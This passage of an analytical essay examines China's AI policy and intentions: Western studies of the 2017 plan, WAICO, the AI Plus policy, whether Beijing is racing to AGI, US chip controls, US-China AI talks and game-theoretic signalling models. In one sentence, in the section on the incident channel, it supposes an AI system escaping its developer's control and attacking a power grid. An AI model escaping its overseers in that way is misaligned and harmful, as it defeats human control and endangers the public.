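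The United States was trying something similar. The Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015 to work with technology companies, and in April 2017 it started Project Maven, which used AI, some of it from Google, to analyse drone video. Google let its contract lapse after its employees protested. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse, especially since Ding found that the central government was seeking more influence over big technology firms through Party committees and special shareholdings. This difference greatly affects how quickly China can turn commercial AI into weapons, but it comes from the Party's power at home and would exist whatever the Party wanted abroad.

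### What Western analysts made of it

The early Western studies asked different questions and used different evidence. Ding relied on Chinese texts he had translated, industry statistics and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. He concluded that economic benefit was the main immediate reason for China's interest in AI, and that talk of China winning an arms race was wrong. He estimated China's and the United States' shares of the world's AI hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and combined them into a score out of 100 for each country. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, and data would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other factors for the scores to be equal.

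Gregory Allen, an American defence analyst, made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 to attend conferences and meet diplomats, military researchers and executives. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, he concluded that China's leaders, including Xi, believed AI would be critical to future military and economic power. They also wanted to depend less on foreign technology, which had become more urgent in 2018, when American export restrictions brought the Chinese electronics company ZTE close to bankruptcy.

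Allen also heard a good deal of anxiety about AI. Fu Ying, a senior member of China's legislature, publicly called for countries to cooperate against the threat from AI. One official told him privately that states might attack one another more readily if machines did the fighting. Yet China was developing and exporting armed drones, and an executive at one of its largest defence companies said that greater military use of AI was inevitable. In April 2018 China backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have stopped almost nothing. Roberts and colleagues add that it would have covered only the use of such weapons, not their development.

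Allen doubted that this proved the officials insincere, because governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. He is probably right about the people he met, although they had an obvious incentive to sound reasonable to an American visitor. Their mixture of worry and ambition fits Glaser's description of a mixed state.

Roberts and colleagues relied on policy documents and earlier research, and placed military AI in a longer history. They argue that China has looked for "trump-card" weapons that exploit American weaknesses since the late 1990s, because it could not match American spending. In 2019 its military budget was still about a third of the American one. They describe the search for these weapons as a way of challenging American hegemony. One would also expect it of any weaker state that thought it might have to fight the United States.

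The plan's sentence about a leap refers to national competitiveness as a whole, and mentions national security as one purpose alongside economic and social development. Both Allen and Roberts et al. read too much into it when they present the plan as urging "leapfrog" advances in military technology. They had better evidence in an interview with Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology committee. He said that AI offered a rare chance to take shortcuts and surpass rivals.

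By 2021 some American readers were much less interested in China's motives. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise it, published its final report that March. The commission's leaders wrote in their *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that they took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that America had to win the competition. The *Final Report Executive Summary* warned that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. The commission cited China's plans, resources and progress as evidence. It also cited a campaign to acquire foreign technology by legal and illegal means, and put the cost of Chinese intellectual property theft at $300 billion to $600 billion a year, according to The Debrief.

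Those are good reasons to protect American research whatever China's motives are. But going from "China wants to lead" to "we must win" assumes that Chinese leadership would be dangerous, which the plan can't establish. Theft is also weak evidence of that danger, because a frightened state that was behind would steal technology as eagerly as a greedy one.

### American plans for leadership

China's drafters had American models to work from. The Obama administration issued three reports on AI in 2016, including a national research plan that *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) mentions alongside China's. Ding notes that some analysts thought the Chinese plan was so similar to these reports that its drafters must have known them well. In February 2019 Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. It linked that leadership to national security and to shaping AI's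 global development in line with American values. The Pentagon published a summary of its AI strategy the next day.

The comparison shows that a government can seek leadership in AI, and recruit private companies for defence work, without planning conquest. This weakens any argument that rests only on the Chinese plan's wording. But the United States wanted to keep its lead, while China was behind and wanted to lead, so Chinese success would change the distribution of power. The loosest definition of revisionism would therefore cover China's goal, but it would also cover any poor country's hope of becoming rich. Schweller's definition, which requires force, would not cover China's goal.

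### Which targets China met

China probably met the main goal for 2020. CNAS reports that Chinese leaders believed by mid-2018 that the country had already joined the first rank internationally. A Tsinghua University study from that year put China first in AI research papers, patents and venture capital, but found only 977 top AI researchers there, compared with 5,518 in the United States. The plan also called for initial ethical norms in some areas by 2020, and an expert committee under the science ministry published eight principles in June 2019. That target was easy to meet because publishing principles takes little effort. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* describes a large gap between China's broad principles and the standards and laws needed to put them into practice.

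The output targets are harder to judge because the result depends on which firms count as core AI. By the Chinese government's own count, the core industry had reached 500 billion yuan by mid-2023, well above the target for 2025.

Some of the other 2025 goals were almost certain to be met. One was for China to lead the world in some technologies and applications, and the drafters claimed in 2017 that it already led in voice and image recognition. By 2025 China also had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, though no general AI law. It is debatable whether China achieved the "major breakthroughs" in basic theory that the plan called for. The best candidate may be the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, which came close to OpenAI's best publicly available model on several tests. But it was more an advance in engineering than in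 theory. The plan may also have contributed little to it, since DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and was not one of the original national champions.

Meeting these targets shows that China can become strong in AI quickly, which makes its aims more important. It does not show what those aims are, because a government driven by fear, greed or simply a desire for growth would have tried to meet the same targets.

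How China divided its effort between military and commercial AI is slightly more informative. In early 2018 its defence ministry set up two new research centres for AI and unmanned systems, which within about a year had just over 200 researchers together, while SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, had about 600. Allen contrasts China with the Soviet Union, which gave its military priority access to the chip-making equipment it had illegally imported and never built a competitive industry. China used foreign technology mainly to build commercial companies. A government expecting to fight soon might have chosen the Soviet approach. But Allen also thought China's leaders had concluded that strong commercial industries would do more for national security in the long run, and a patient revisionist would have reached the same conclusion.

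## China's AI policy documents since 2023

In October 2022 the US government barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. China's leaders had hoped since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Now they saw more to gain from leading, and they saw the US trying to slow them down. They have since issued proposals to foreign governments for governing AI, and industrial policies that tell Chinese officials what to do. As with Party texts, the instructions to officials are better evidence of what Beijing wants.

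### Proposals to other governments

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warns of "unpredictable risks" and asks governments to give development and security equal weight. In passages quoted in IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), it says every country should have equal rights to develop AI, whatever its "size, strength or social system", and opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Global Times, a Party newspaper, reported that it also calls for testing systems according to their level of risk and for protecting privacy. The initiative says that AI should always stay under human control and that the major powers should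 be careful about using it in war.

The initiative commits China to very little, since it sets no deadlines, pledges no money and places no limits on any particular system. China's ambassador sent the text to the UN within a week, in his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). In November 2023 China signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI at a British summit at Bletchley Park. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI skills and equipment. Both steps were consistent with the initiative and required little of China.

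China's next proposal, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), was more practical. Premier Li Qiang announced it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The American standards body ANSI noted in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) that *America's AI Action Plan* had come out a few days earlier. China's plan describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity", and its 13 points cover data centres, shared data, technical standards, energy use, safety testing and help for developing countries. China also backed a UN scientific panel on AI and a yearly UN dialogue, which the General Assembly set up the following month.

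In the same speech, Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (China Daily, 2025). No country publicly joined it for a year. Then 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says WAICO will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". This is China's most substantial step in AI governance so far, because an organisation can have a budget and staff to carry on the work.

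### Sharing AI or building a bloc

Beijing says WAICO will share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise go without them. At the 2026 conference Xi said AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported. The organisation offers training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Many poorer governments want these things, and the United States has been slow to provide them. Membership is open to every sovereign state, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

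Critics see an attempt to organise other countries around Chinese technology. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) stresses that WAICO sits outside the UN system and reads it as a sign that Beijing wants to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. A company whose equipment already meets a standard can sell it more easily than a rival that has to redesign. The advantage from infrastructure lasts even longer, because a government that builds its data centres around Huawei's chips will have software written for them and will probably buy its next chips from Huawei too.

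The membership fits the critics' account fairly well. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, together with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Neither the United States nor any European Union member signed. But Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan are not Chinese satellites. All three do a lot of business with American technology companies, and they gave up none of it by signing.

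The conference around the signing was also a trade fair. Visitors declared plans to buy 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of goods and services, a quarter more than the year before, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Such plans often fall through, but the figure shows how closely Beijing's diplomacy and Chinese companies' sales are linked.

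China's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese service (2026). This is in some tension with China having set up an organisation outside the UN two months earlier. A state that wanted only to spread AI skills could have paid for a UN programme, but it would have had less control over the agenda, and most great powers prefer to run the institutions they pay for.

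Washington is also building a group around its own technology. In mid-November 2026 it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. A Chinese spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form "closed and exclusive" circles (China News Service, 2026). Beijing had said almost exactly the same in 2023. The principle suits a country that others are shutting out, and China did not apply it to its own export controls on rare earths in October 2025. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a commentary on WAICO, contrasts a Chinese path of open development with an American one of export controls. Beijing would like poorer countries to see the choice this way, and the chip controls make the contrast easier to believe.

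The two accounts of WAICO are more compatible than their supporters suggest. China can share useful technology and gain influence by doing so, as the United States did when it trained foreign engineers and sold them American computers. The evidence supports the view that Beijing wants to be the main supplier and rule-maker for much of the developing world. It doesn't yet show a closed bloc, because members remain free to buy from anyone, but it would if WAICO tied its help to Chinese chips or adopted standards that American products could not meet. China's aim is revisionist in Mastro's sense, since it would change who writes the rules.

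### Spreading AI through the economy

The domestic documents are much more specific. In August 2025 the State Council published its opinions on the "AI Plus" policy, which is meant to put AI into nearly every part of Chinese life. The policy covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are for more than 70 percent of potential users to adopt smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The State Council did not explain exactly how to measure adoption, so officials will have some freedom to declare success.

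Ministries and provinces have since written their own versions, as they did after the 2017 plan. In January 2026, for example, the industry ministry and seven other agencies set targets for manufacturing by 2027, including 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 example uses for other factories to copy. But generative AI was already spreading before the State Council published the policy, with the number of users in China roughly doubling to 515 million in the first half of 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) notes that the U.S. government, by contrast, has no formal plan for its whole digital economy.

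The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 carries more authority. The Party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the plan in October 2025, and the legislature approved the full version in March 2026. The Central Committee called for carrying out AI Plus across the board and seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. It also wanted AI to change how scientists do research, and it promised better laws and ethical rules. In a separate passage, it called for "extraordinary measures" to make decisive breakthroughs in a short list of technologies, beginning with integrated circuits.

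The government has acted on that passage. Reuters reported in November 2025 that it had told data centres receiving state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects in early construction had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. The order helped Chinese chipmakers, but people training models had to use weaker hardware.

The ambitious wording in these documents is mostly about using AI and making the chips it needs. The State Council's opinions on AI Plus don't mention AGI.

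### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Many Americans nevertheless believe that China is racing to build AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China does. One of its members told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's report contained little evidence that Beijing had a comparable programme.

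A government is racing if it gathers money, chips and people to reach AGI before its rivals, and makes serious sacrifices elsewhere to do it. Almost every large AI company now says it wants AGI. A government that simply allows its companies to try is not racing, even though it may gain a great deal if they succeed.

Some of the evidence for an AGI race comes from China's top leaders. In April 2023 the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials who lead the Party, said that China should attach importance to developing AGI and to preventing its risks. The next month, the city of Beijing published measures to promote AGI. The city also supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Zhu Songchun, compared AGI in 2023 to the nuclear weapons and satellite programmes of the Mao era and asked the state to treat it as seriously. Zhu sits on a national advisory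 body, but his institute would benefit from state funding for AGI.

The companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards AI far more capable than people. Xi invited Liang and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, so he presumably knows what their companies are trying to do and does not object.

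But Xi's fullest statement on AI is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China should use the advantages of its system for mobilising the whole nation, rely on itself, and emphasise practical applications. Hawks and doves can each quote parts of this, but as a whole it describes a national effort to become self-sufficient and put AI to use. Xi did not present AGI as the goal, although the Politburo had singled it out two years earlier.

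The spending figures also suggest that China isn't racing. Bank of America estimated that Chinese companies and the government would together invest up to $98 billion in AI in 2025, more than half of it from the government. Five American technology companies alone have committed more than $650 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026, according to The Next Web. Neither the difference in years nor China's lower building costs accounts for a gap that large. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group could identify, and China had about 15 percent.

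A secret Chinese programme could be missing from these figures. It would be difficult to hide, though, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips and as much electricity as a city. Satellite images can show the buildings and power lines. China could still pool the chips its companies already own, and outsiders might not notice for some months.

The Chinese military's purchasing shows wide interest in AI but no single large project. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices that the military published in 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were young private companies with no declared state ownership. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model to drive itself.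 The military is adapting commercial AI to its own needs, as the 2017 plan called for. These purchases would make China more dangerous in a war over Taiwan, but they don't suggest that its generals are waiting for AGI.

People who doubt that there is an AI race often cite China's safety rules, which do show that the government cares about more than speed. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of many public chatbots and register them with the authorities before release. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. But the 2023 rules are largely about keeping political control of what chatbots tell people, and they exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public. A laboratory can therefore train the most powerful model it can afford without breaking these rules. China's cyberspace regulator has also backed a safety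 framework whose 2025 version covers the danger of people losing control of AI. This shows that its officials have thought about the problem, but the framework is voluntary.

*Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (Axios, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities in a 2026 memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. If he is right, Chinese laboratories badly want to stay near the frontier. But copying is also the cheapest way to get good models for factories and offices, so it would serve either a strategy of staying near the frontier or one of using AI throughout the economy.

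On balance, several Chinese companies are racing towards AGI, while the government is putting most of its effort into chips and applications. Jeffrey Ding, whose early study of the 2017 plan found mainly economic motives, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have usually overtaken their rivals by spreading a general technology such as electricity through their economies, rather than by inventing it first. If that is true of AI, the government's focus on applications offers limited reassurance, because a Chinese government that wanted to displace the United States might choose AI Plus as a good way to do it. The policy is good evidence of how Beijing is pursuing power, but we can infer little from it about what Beijing would do with that power.

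### Why chip controls make China's choices hard to read

The American chip controls also make China's intentions harder to judge, because a government that can't get enough chips may look uninterested in AGI when it is only unable to compete. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next step towards AGI takes a training run on 500,000 advanced chips, and China can put together only 200,000. A Chinese government determined to build AGI could not do the run this year, so it would sensibly use its chips for smaller, cheaper models, spread those models through the economy, and spend heavily on making more chips. A government that had never cared about AGI would do almost the same, and the two would clearly act differently only if China had 500,000 chips to spare.

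Chinese engineers say this is their situation. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Both men had a reason to ask for more chips, but the figures on computing power support what they said.

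US export controls on chips also make the evidence for a race harder to interpret. China's spending on chip factories may be preparation for a contest with the United States, but any country that lost its supply of a vital product would try to make it at home. Johnston's old worry that American suspicion might create the hostility that Americans feared applies here too. Even if China had been content to buy American chips, it now has a strong reason to want independence from the United States.

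China's response to the chips it is allowed to buy is more revealing. The Trump administration licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, and takes a quarter of the revenue. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders", which he put down to China's wish to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If so, China has been turning down computing power that its laboratories could use now, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that a few months might decide the race but fits a government that expects a long competition and fears dependence on its rival more than delay.

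Another possible reason for the shortage of orders is that Chinese companies could, until recently, rent better chips in data centres abroad, so they had less need to buy older ones. The law controlled the export of chips to China, but it did not stop a Chinese engineer from using the same chips in Malaysia over the internet.

The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Its rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to these chips. That suggests rented chips mattered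 a great deal to at least one leading laboratory.

The rule therefore creates a rough test. If Beijing now lets its companies buy H200s in large numbers, it will look as though orders were low earlier because chips were easy to rent. If orders stay low and Chinese laboratories fall behind, it will be much clearer that Beijing puts self-sufficiency ahead of reaching AGI first. Smuggling or a sudden improvement in Huawei's chips could make the test unreliable.

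The spread of Chinese open-weight models raises the same difficulty. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the numbers that make them work, and then run or alter the models on their own computers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released strong ones. American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have used Chinese models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

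People who think China wants to share AI can point to these models, which are free and can be adapted by poorer countries to their own languages. People who expect China to form a bloc worry that users will come to depend on Chinese suppliers. The two Republican chairmen whose report The Record described think removing the models later would take years. The models also seem to be evidence against a secret race to AGI, since a government in such a race would be unlikely to let its companies give their best work to Americans.

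A shortage of chips may be a simpler explanation for much of Chinese companies' willingness to release model weights. A company that sells access to a closed model needs enough chips to run it for every customer, whereas users who download the weights supply their own. Releasing weights therefore lets a company attract developers worldwide, learn from their improvements and build a reputation without having the chips to serve them all. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, which suggests that it shares weights when this is good for business. If Chinese companies closed most of their models once they had enough chips, their current openness would be weak evidence that Beijing wants to share.

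### What Trump and Xi have agreed

China's conduct in talks with the United States could show how it weighs the risks of AI against the advantages of being ahead. The talks have produced modest results so far.

| Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks, with no agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
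| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to new talks between their governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | According to Bessent, a promise to keep people involved in military decisions |

The Geneva talks had no successor for two years. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the channel did not survive the change of American president. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, add that Geneva stalled because the two sides' political and technical people did not match up. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington was more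 interested in the risks of the technology. China's willingness to talk may therefore be evidence that it wants calm relations rather than that it is especially worried about AI.

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Chinese and US leaders agreed to resume intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They also set up a trade board, but the Council on Foreign Relations expected it to leave out the hardest subjects, including AI and advanced chips (*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*). The first session of the renewed AI dialogue took place in September as part of wider trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

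When Xi visited Washington later that month, he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The State Council's version of the agreement uses the name "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is trivial, but it shows that each government was willing to describe the deal in its own way.

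The incident channel is the most useful result. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an act of war, and a quick warning from Washington could prevent a disaster. But neither government has said publicly which incidents would require a warning. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

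Bessent said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but his wording left the scope uncertain. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and later said only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would require a person to take part in a drone's choice of target, while the second would let the drone choose alone as long as a person had ordered the attack.

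Xinhua's account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. That is close to what China proposed in 2023. Perhaps Xi made the promise and Beijing chose not to publicise it, or perhaps Bessent presented a general remark as a firmer commitment. The promise is weak evidence of Chinese restraint until China confirms it in its own words.

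### Chinese answers to calls for a slowdown

The summits took place while several leaders of American AI companies were asking for slower development of the most powerful systems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for this in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. American opponents usually reply that China would not slow down too.

Beijing has not said clearly whether it would slow AI development. In late September its foreign ministry offered to continue talking to the United States about AI, and in November Xi again called for human control, but neither proposed a slower pace. The dialogue the two governments planned for November covered model testing and incident reporting but included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

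China's silence would be stronger evidence if Washington had made an offer for Xi to accept or refuse. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Bessent also wants American laboratories to stay ahead of Chinese ones. A country that is behind would gain from a slowdown if the leading country slowed more than it did, but an agreement that froze both where they stood would make its inferiority permanent. China might therefore reject such an agreement even if it wanted only security.

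Chinese specialists who favour cooperation are asking for limited steps. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks, given how fast the technology was moving. Another Tsinghua University expert, quoted in AI Safety in China, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested joint exercises, shared terms for describing risks and exchanges on how to test models. MacCarthy and Schonander take a similar view from the American side and would keep export controls out of the talks. That would make the talks easier to hold but leave out the American policy that most affects what China can do in AI.

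## Whether evidence could settle the question before transformative AI

Much of what China has done, from joining the World Trade Organization to digging missile silos, would make sense for either a status quo or a revisionist power, so more conduct of the same kind won't settle which it is. As with Johnston's test, an act is evidence only to the extent that one kind of state is more likely to do it than the other.

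### How much one act can show

Suppose someone thinks China is equally likely to be revisionist or status quo, and China then joins a new international body. Joining is easy and useful, so a status quo China would have an 80 percent chance of joining and a revisionist China a 60 percent chance. All the numbers here are illustrative. If we imagine 100 Chinas, 50 of each kind, then 40 of the status quo ones and 30 of the revisionist ones would join. Revisionists make up 30 of those 70, so the chance that China is revisionist falls from 50 percent to 43 percent.

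Suppose China makes a sacrifice, such as destroying missiles that it would need to attack its neighbours and letting foreigners watch. Even a status quo China might be too nervous to do this, so put the probability that it would at 0.30, and the probability that a revisionist China would at 0.03. If China does it, the chance that it is revisionist falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. If China doesn't, the chance rises only to 58 percent, because a status quo China would probably have refused too. On these numbers, a refusal is weak evidence that China is revisionist, although American hawks sometimes argue that China could easily prove its good intentions and has chosen not to.

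Eight acts that required little sacrifice would be as strong evidence as the one that required a large sacrifice, but only if the eight were independent of one another. They probably wouldn't be, because a revisionist government that had decided to look cooperative would do all eight for the same reason.

People also start with different estimates. A hawk who thought China 80 percent likely to be revisionist would lower his estimate to 29 percent after the costly act, if he accepted the probabilities. But he might think a cunning revisionist would perform the act with a probability of 0.15, in which case he would lower his estimate only to 67 percent. Much of the argument over China is about probabilities like that one, which nobody can measure.

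### Whether China could send a signal worth believing

Charles Glaser is fairly optimistic that governments can learn about each other in this way. In his theory, a state that responds to another state's restraint by holding back too, when it could have armed, shows that it is not motivated by greed. Glaser thinks the United States and China can take the risk of trying this because both are easy to defend, so neither would lose much if the other cheated.

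Andrew Kydd, another American political scientist, worked out in a 2005 book how two distrustful states could find a suitable act. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe his model as a two-round game. In each round, both governments choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. If both refuse, neither gains anything. A government that cooperates while the other cheats loses 1. A benign government gains 2 when both cooperate and 1 from cheating a cooperating partner. For a hostile government these two gains are reversed, so it would rather cheat. Each government knows its own type but not the other's.

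The outcome depends on how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second. If the first round hardly matters, a hostile government will cooperate to win trust, then cheat when the stakes are higher. If the first round matters too much, even a benign government will be afraid to cooperate. In between, benign governments cooperate and hostile ones cheat immediately, so the first round reveals which is which. Kydd showed that this middle range always exists. Both types lose the same amount when a partner cheats them, but only the hostile type prefers cheating to cooperation, so the benign type is always more willing to risk cooperating.

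The range of stakes that works can be very narrow, though. With these payoffs, if each side sees a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, the first round works as a test when its stakes are between about two-thirds and twice those of the second round. If each side sees only a one-in-ten chance, the first round's stakes have to be between 20 and 25 percent of the second round's. Negotiators who cannot measure the stakes that precisely could easily set them outside the range.

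Yoder and Haynes tried the game on 321 people, nearly all of them Purdue University undergraduates, who played for small sums. The mechanism worked roughly as Kydd expected. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60 percent of cooperative signals came from benign players, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was benign. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, the share was almost 85 percent. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were in the middle. But distrust prevented more cooperation than the theory predicts. When players started with only a one-in-three chance that the other was benign, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with middling first-round stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for the Politburo, but they had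 the clear rules and exact probabilities that governments lack.

China's rise adds difficulties that the basic game leaves out. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states find it harder to show they are harmless than to show they are willing to fight. A rising revisionist has good reason to bide its time, because early defiance might provoke its rivals into stopping its rise. Rising also makes a state's threats more credible, because it will become more able to carry them out.

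Reassuring a rival also tends to require more sacrifice than showing resolve. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished signals that tie a government's hands from signals that sink costs. A leader who publicly promises to fight for an island ties his hands, because people at home will punish him if he retreats, but he gives up nothing if he meant the promise. A nationalist public is unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to be gentle with a rival, so a state that wants to reassure others usually has to sink costs, for instance by giving up weapons that also protect it from third countries. China would have to consider India as well as the United States.

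Yoder adds that outsiders often can't tell what an act is about. In the late nineteenth century, Britain had trouble judging whether a protectionist United States opposed free trade or was free-riding on Britain's. American officials have had the same trouble with China's reluctance to pay for global public goods. Yoder also mentions a finding that helps the optimists, which is that in most models of this kind the greediest states don't hide their aims, because they want the prize now more than they want extra power later. China's patience since the 1980s is therefore decent evidence that it isn't one of Schweller's wolves, though much weaker evidence that it isn't a patient revisionist.

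Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame thinks the search for such signals is close to hopeless. He argues in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) that only a handful of people know a great power's plans for using force, and they can lie. Knowing that a state only wants security wouldn't help much, since it might plan to become secure by destroying its rivals. Great powers seldom disarm enough to prove they are peaceful, because that would leave them open to attack. Delegates to the 1932 World Disarmament Conference couldn't agree on which weapons were defensive. Peaceful states also have a reason to hide their plans, since looking fierce deters attackers.

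In a later book Rosato went through well-known cases of supposed trust, including Britain and the United States at the end of the nineteenth century and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War, and argued that the governments went on mistrusting each other and competing for advantage. Kydd and Glaser both disputed his original argument, in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

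Rosato is right that certainty is out of reach, but governments rarely need it. Someone whose estimate of the probability that China is revisionist had fallen from 50 percent to 9 percent would have good reason to change American policy on chips, though still some reason to keep watching China. Rosato's conclusion that conflict is "destiny" therefore doesn't follow. His point that great powers rarely disarm is a stronger objection. If a status quo China would take the costly step with a probability of 0.03 and a revisionist China with a probability of 0.003, the step would be just as convincing as before, but very unlikely to happen.

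### What leaders and intelligence services have relied on

Real leaders don't weigh evidence the way these models assume. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how governments judged their adversaries. It covers how Britain saw Nazi Germany, and how officials under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term saw the Soviet Union.

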